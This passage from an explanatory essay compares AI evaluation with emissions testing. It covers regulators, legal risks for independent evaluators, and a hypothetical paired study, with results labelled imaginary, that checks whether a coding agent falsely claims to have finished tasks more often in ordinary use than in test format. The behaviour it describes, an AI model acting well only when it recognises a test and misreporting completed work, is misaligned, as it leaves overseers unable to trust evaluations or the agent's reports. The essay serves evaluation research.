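CARB and EPA could refuse to certify Volkswagen's next models. Betts argues that AI has no equivalent of the Clean Air Act, the American law behind that power. He wrote this before August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. But even in Europe, AI developers, unlike carmakers, don't need a certificate for each new model.

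A tester can get results without a regulator, though. IIHS has no legal power over carmakers, yet carmakers redesigned dozens of models to improve their IIHS ratings. LMArena changed its rules within days of the Llama 4 complaints. Having a regulator doesn't guarantee results either, as the case of the JRC's early diesel measurements in Europe shows.

Even a willing regulator might not know what fix to demand for an AI model. Volkswagen could remove the code that recognised the test, but OpenAI warns that training a model not to reason about tests may only make it better at avoiding detection. Recalling a model would therefore require a reliable way to check whether the fix had worked, and Fiat Chrysler's recall of the Ram shows that this can be difficult even for vehicles.

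### What can happen to the tester

Consumer Reports needed millions of dollars to defend its rollover tests in court. AI evaluators face a similar risk, and many have less money. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports on a workshop where Deb Raji, a researcher who has audited AI systems, said auditors lacked protection against retaliation. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, explained that existing legal protections cover people who test software for security flaws but don't clearly cover those who look for bias or harmful answers.

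Geiger also said that real examples of deterred research would help make the case for new protections, which suggests that advocates didn't have many. *The Leaderboard Illusion* was published even though it named Meta. So critical work is possible, at least for people who use public data, but evaluators who rely on a developer's invitation have more to lose.

### A paired test for a coding agent

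Suppose a developer reports that in 2% of test runs its coding agent falsely claims to have finished a task, and promises to keep the rate below 5% in real use. An outside team could check this with a study designed like the university's.

The team collects 400 programming tasks from people who agree to share them. It gives each task to the agent twice, once in the format of the developer's test and once as an ordinary request within a project. The task, the tools and the model version stay the same. A second developer's agent does the same tasks in both formats and serves as a comparison, as the clean BMW did in the vehicle tests. Graders who don't know which format a result came from decide whether each claim was false, using rules the team set in advance.

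These are imaginary results:

| Share of false claims | Test format | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|
| Agent under test | 2% | 12% |
| Comparison agent | 3% | 4% |

Vishwarupe and colleagues call the difference between the two formats the evaluation differential:

differential = rate in the test − rate in ordinary use = 2% − 12% = −10 percentage points

If the runs are independent, the standard error is:

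√(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 400 + 0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.018

The gap is therefore 10 percentage points, give or take about 3.5, which is too large to be explained by chance. The agent's average over both formats is 7%, the same as for an agent that made false claims 7% of the time in each format. This is why Vishwarupe and colleagues insist on reporting the two rates separately.

Several things could produce the gap without any gaming. Ordinary requests may be vaguer, so the agent misunderstands what counts as finished. The comparison agent's rate barely rose, which is some evidence against this, but that agent might just be better at handling vague requests. The developer might update the model during the test, so the team should alternate between the formats instead of finishing one first. If the ordinary requests include earlier replies that another model wrote, the agent may react to the unfamiliar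 style. The graders could also judge the same answer more harshly in one format, so the team should give them some identical answers in both.

If the gap remains after these checks, the team can change one feature of the test format at a time to find out which one matters. This might distinguish an agent that reacts to signs of a test from one whose test was too easy. It would not show whether the developer had deliberately trained the agent for that format; determining that would require access to the training records.

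A result with no gap would be harder to interpret. The Passat was in ordinary use on the road to Mount Baldy, so its software had no official test to recognise. The team's ordinary requests are still part of a test, and the agent might recognise both formats as tests and behave well in both. To check, the team could ask another copy of the model to sort the records into tests and genuine conversations, as Li and colleagues did. If the copy labelled the ordinary requests as tests much more often than it did genuine conversations, the team could infer little from the missing gap about how the agent behaves with real customers.
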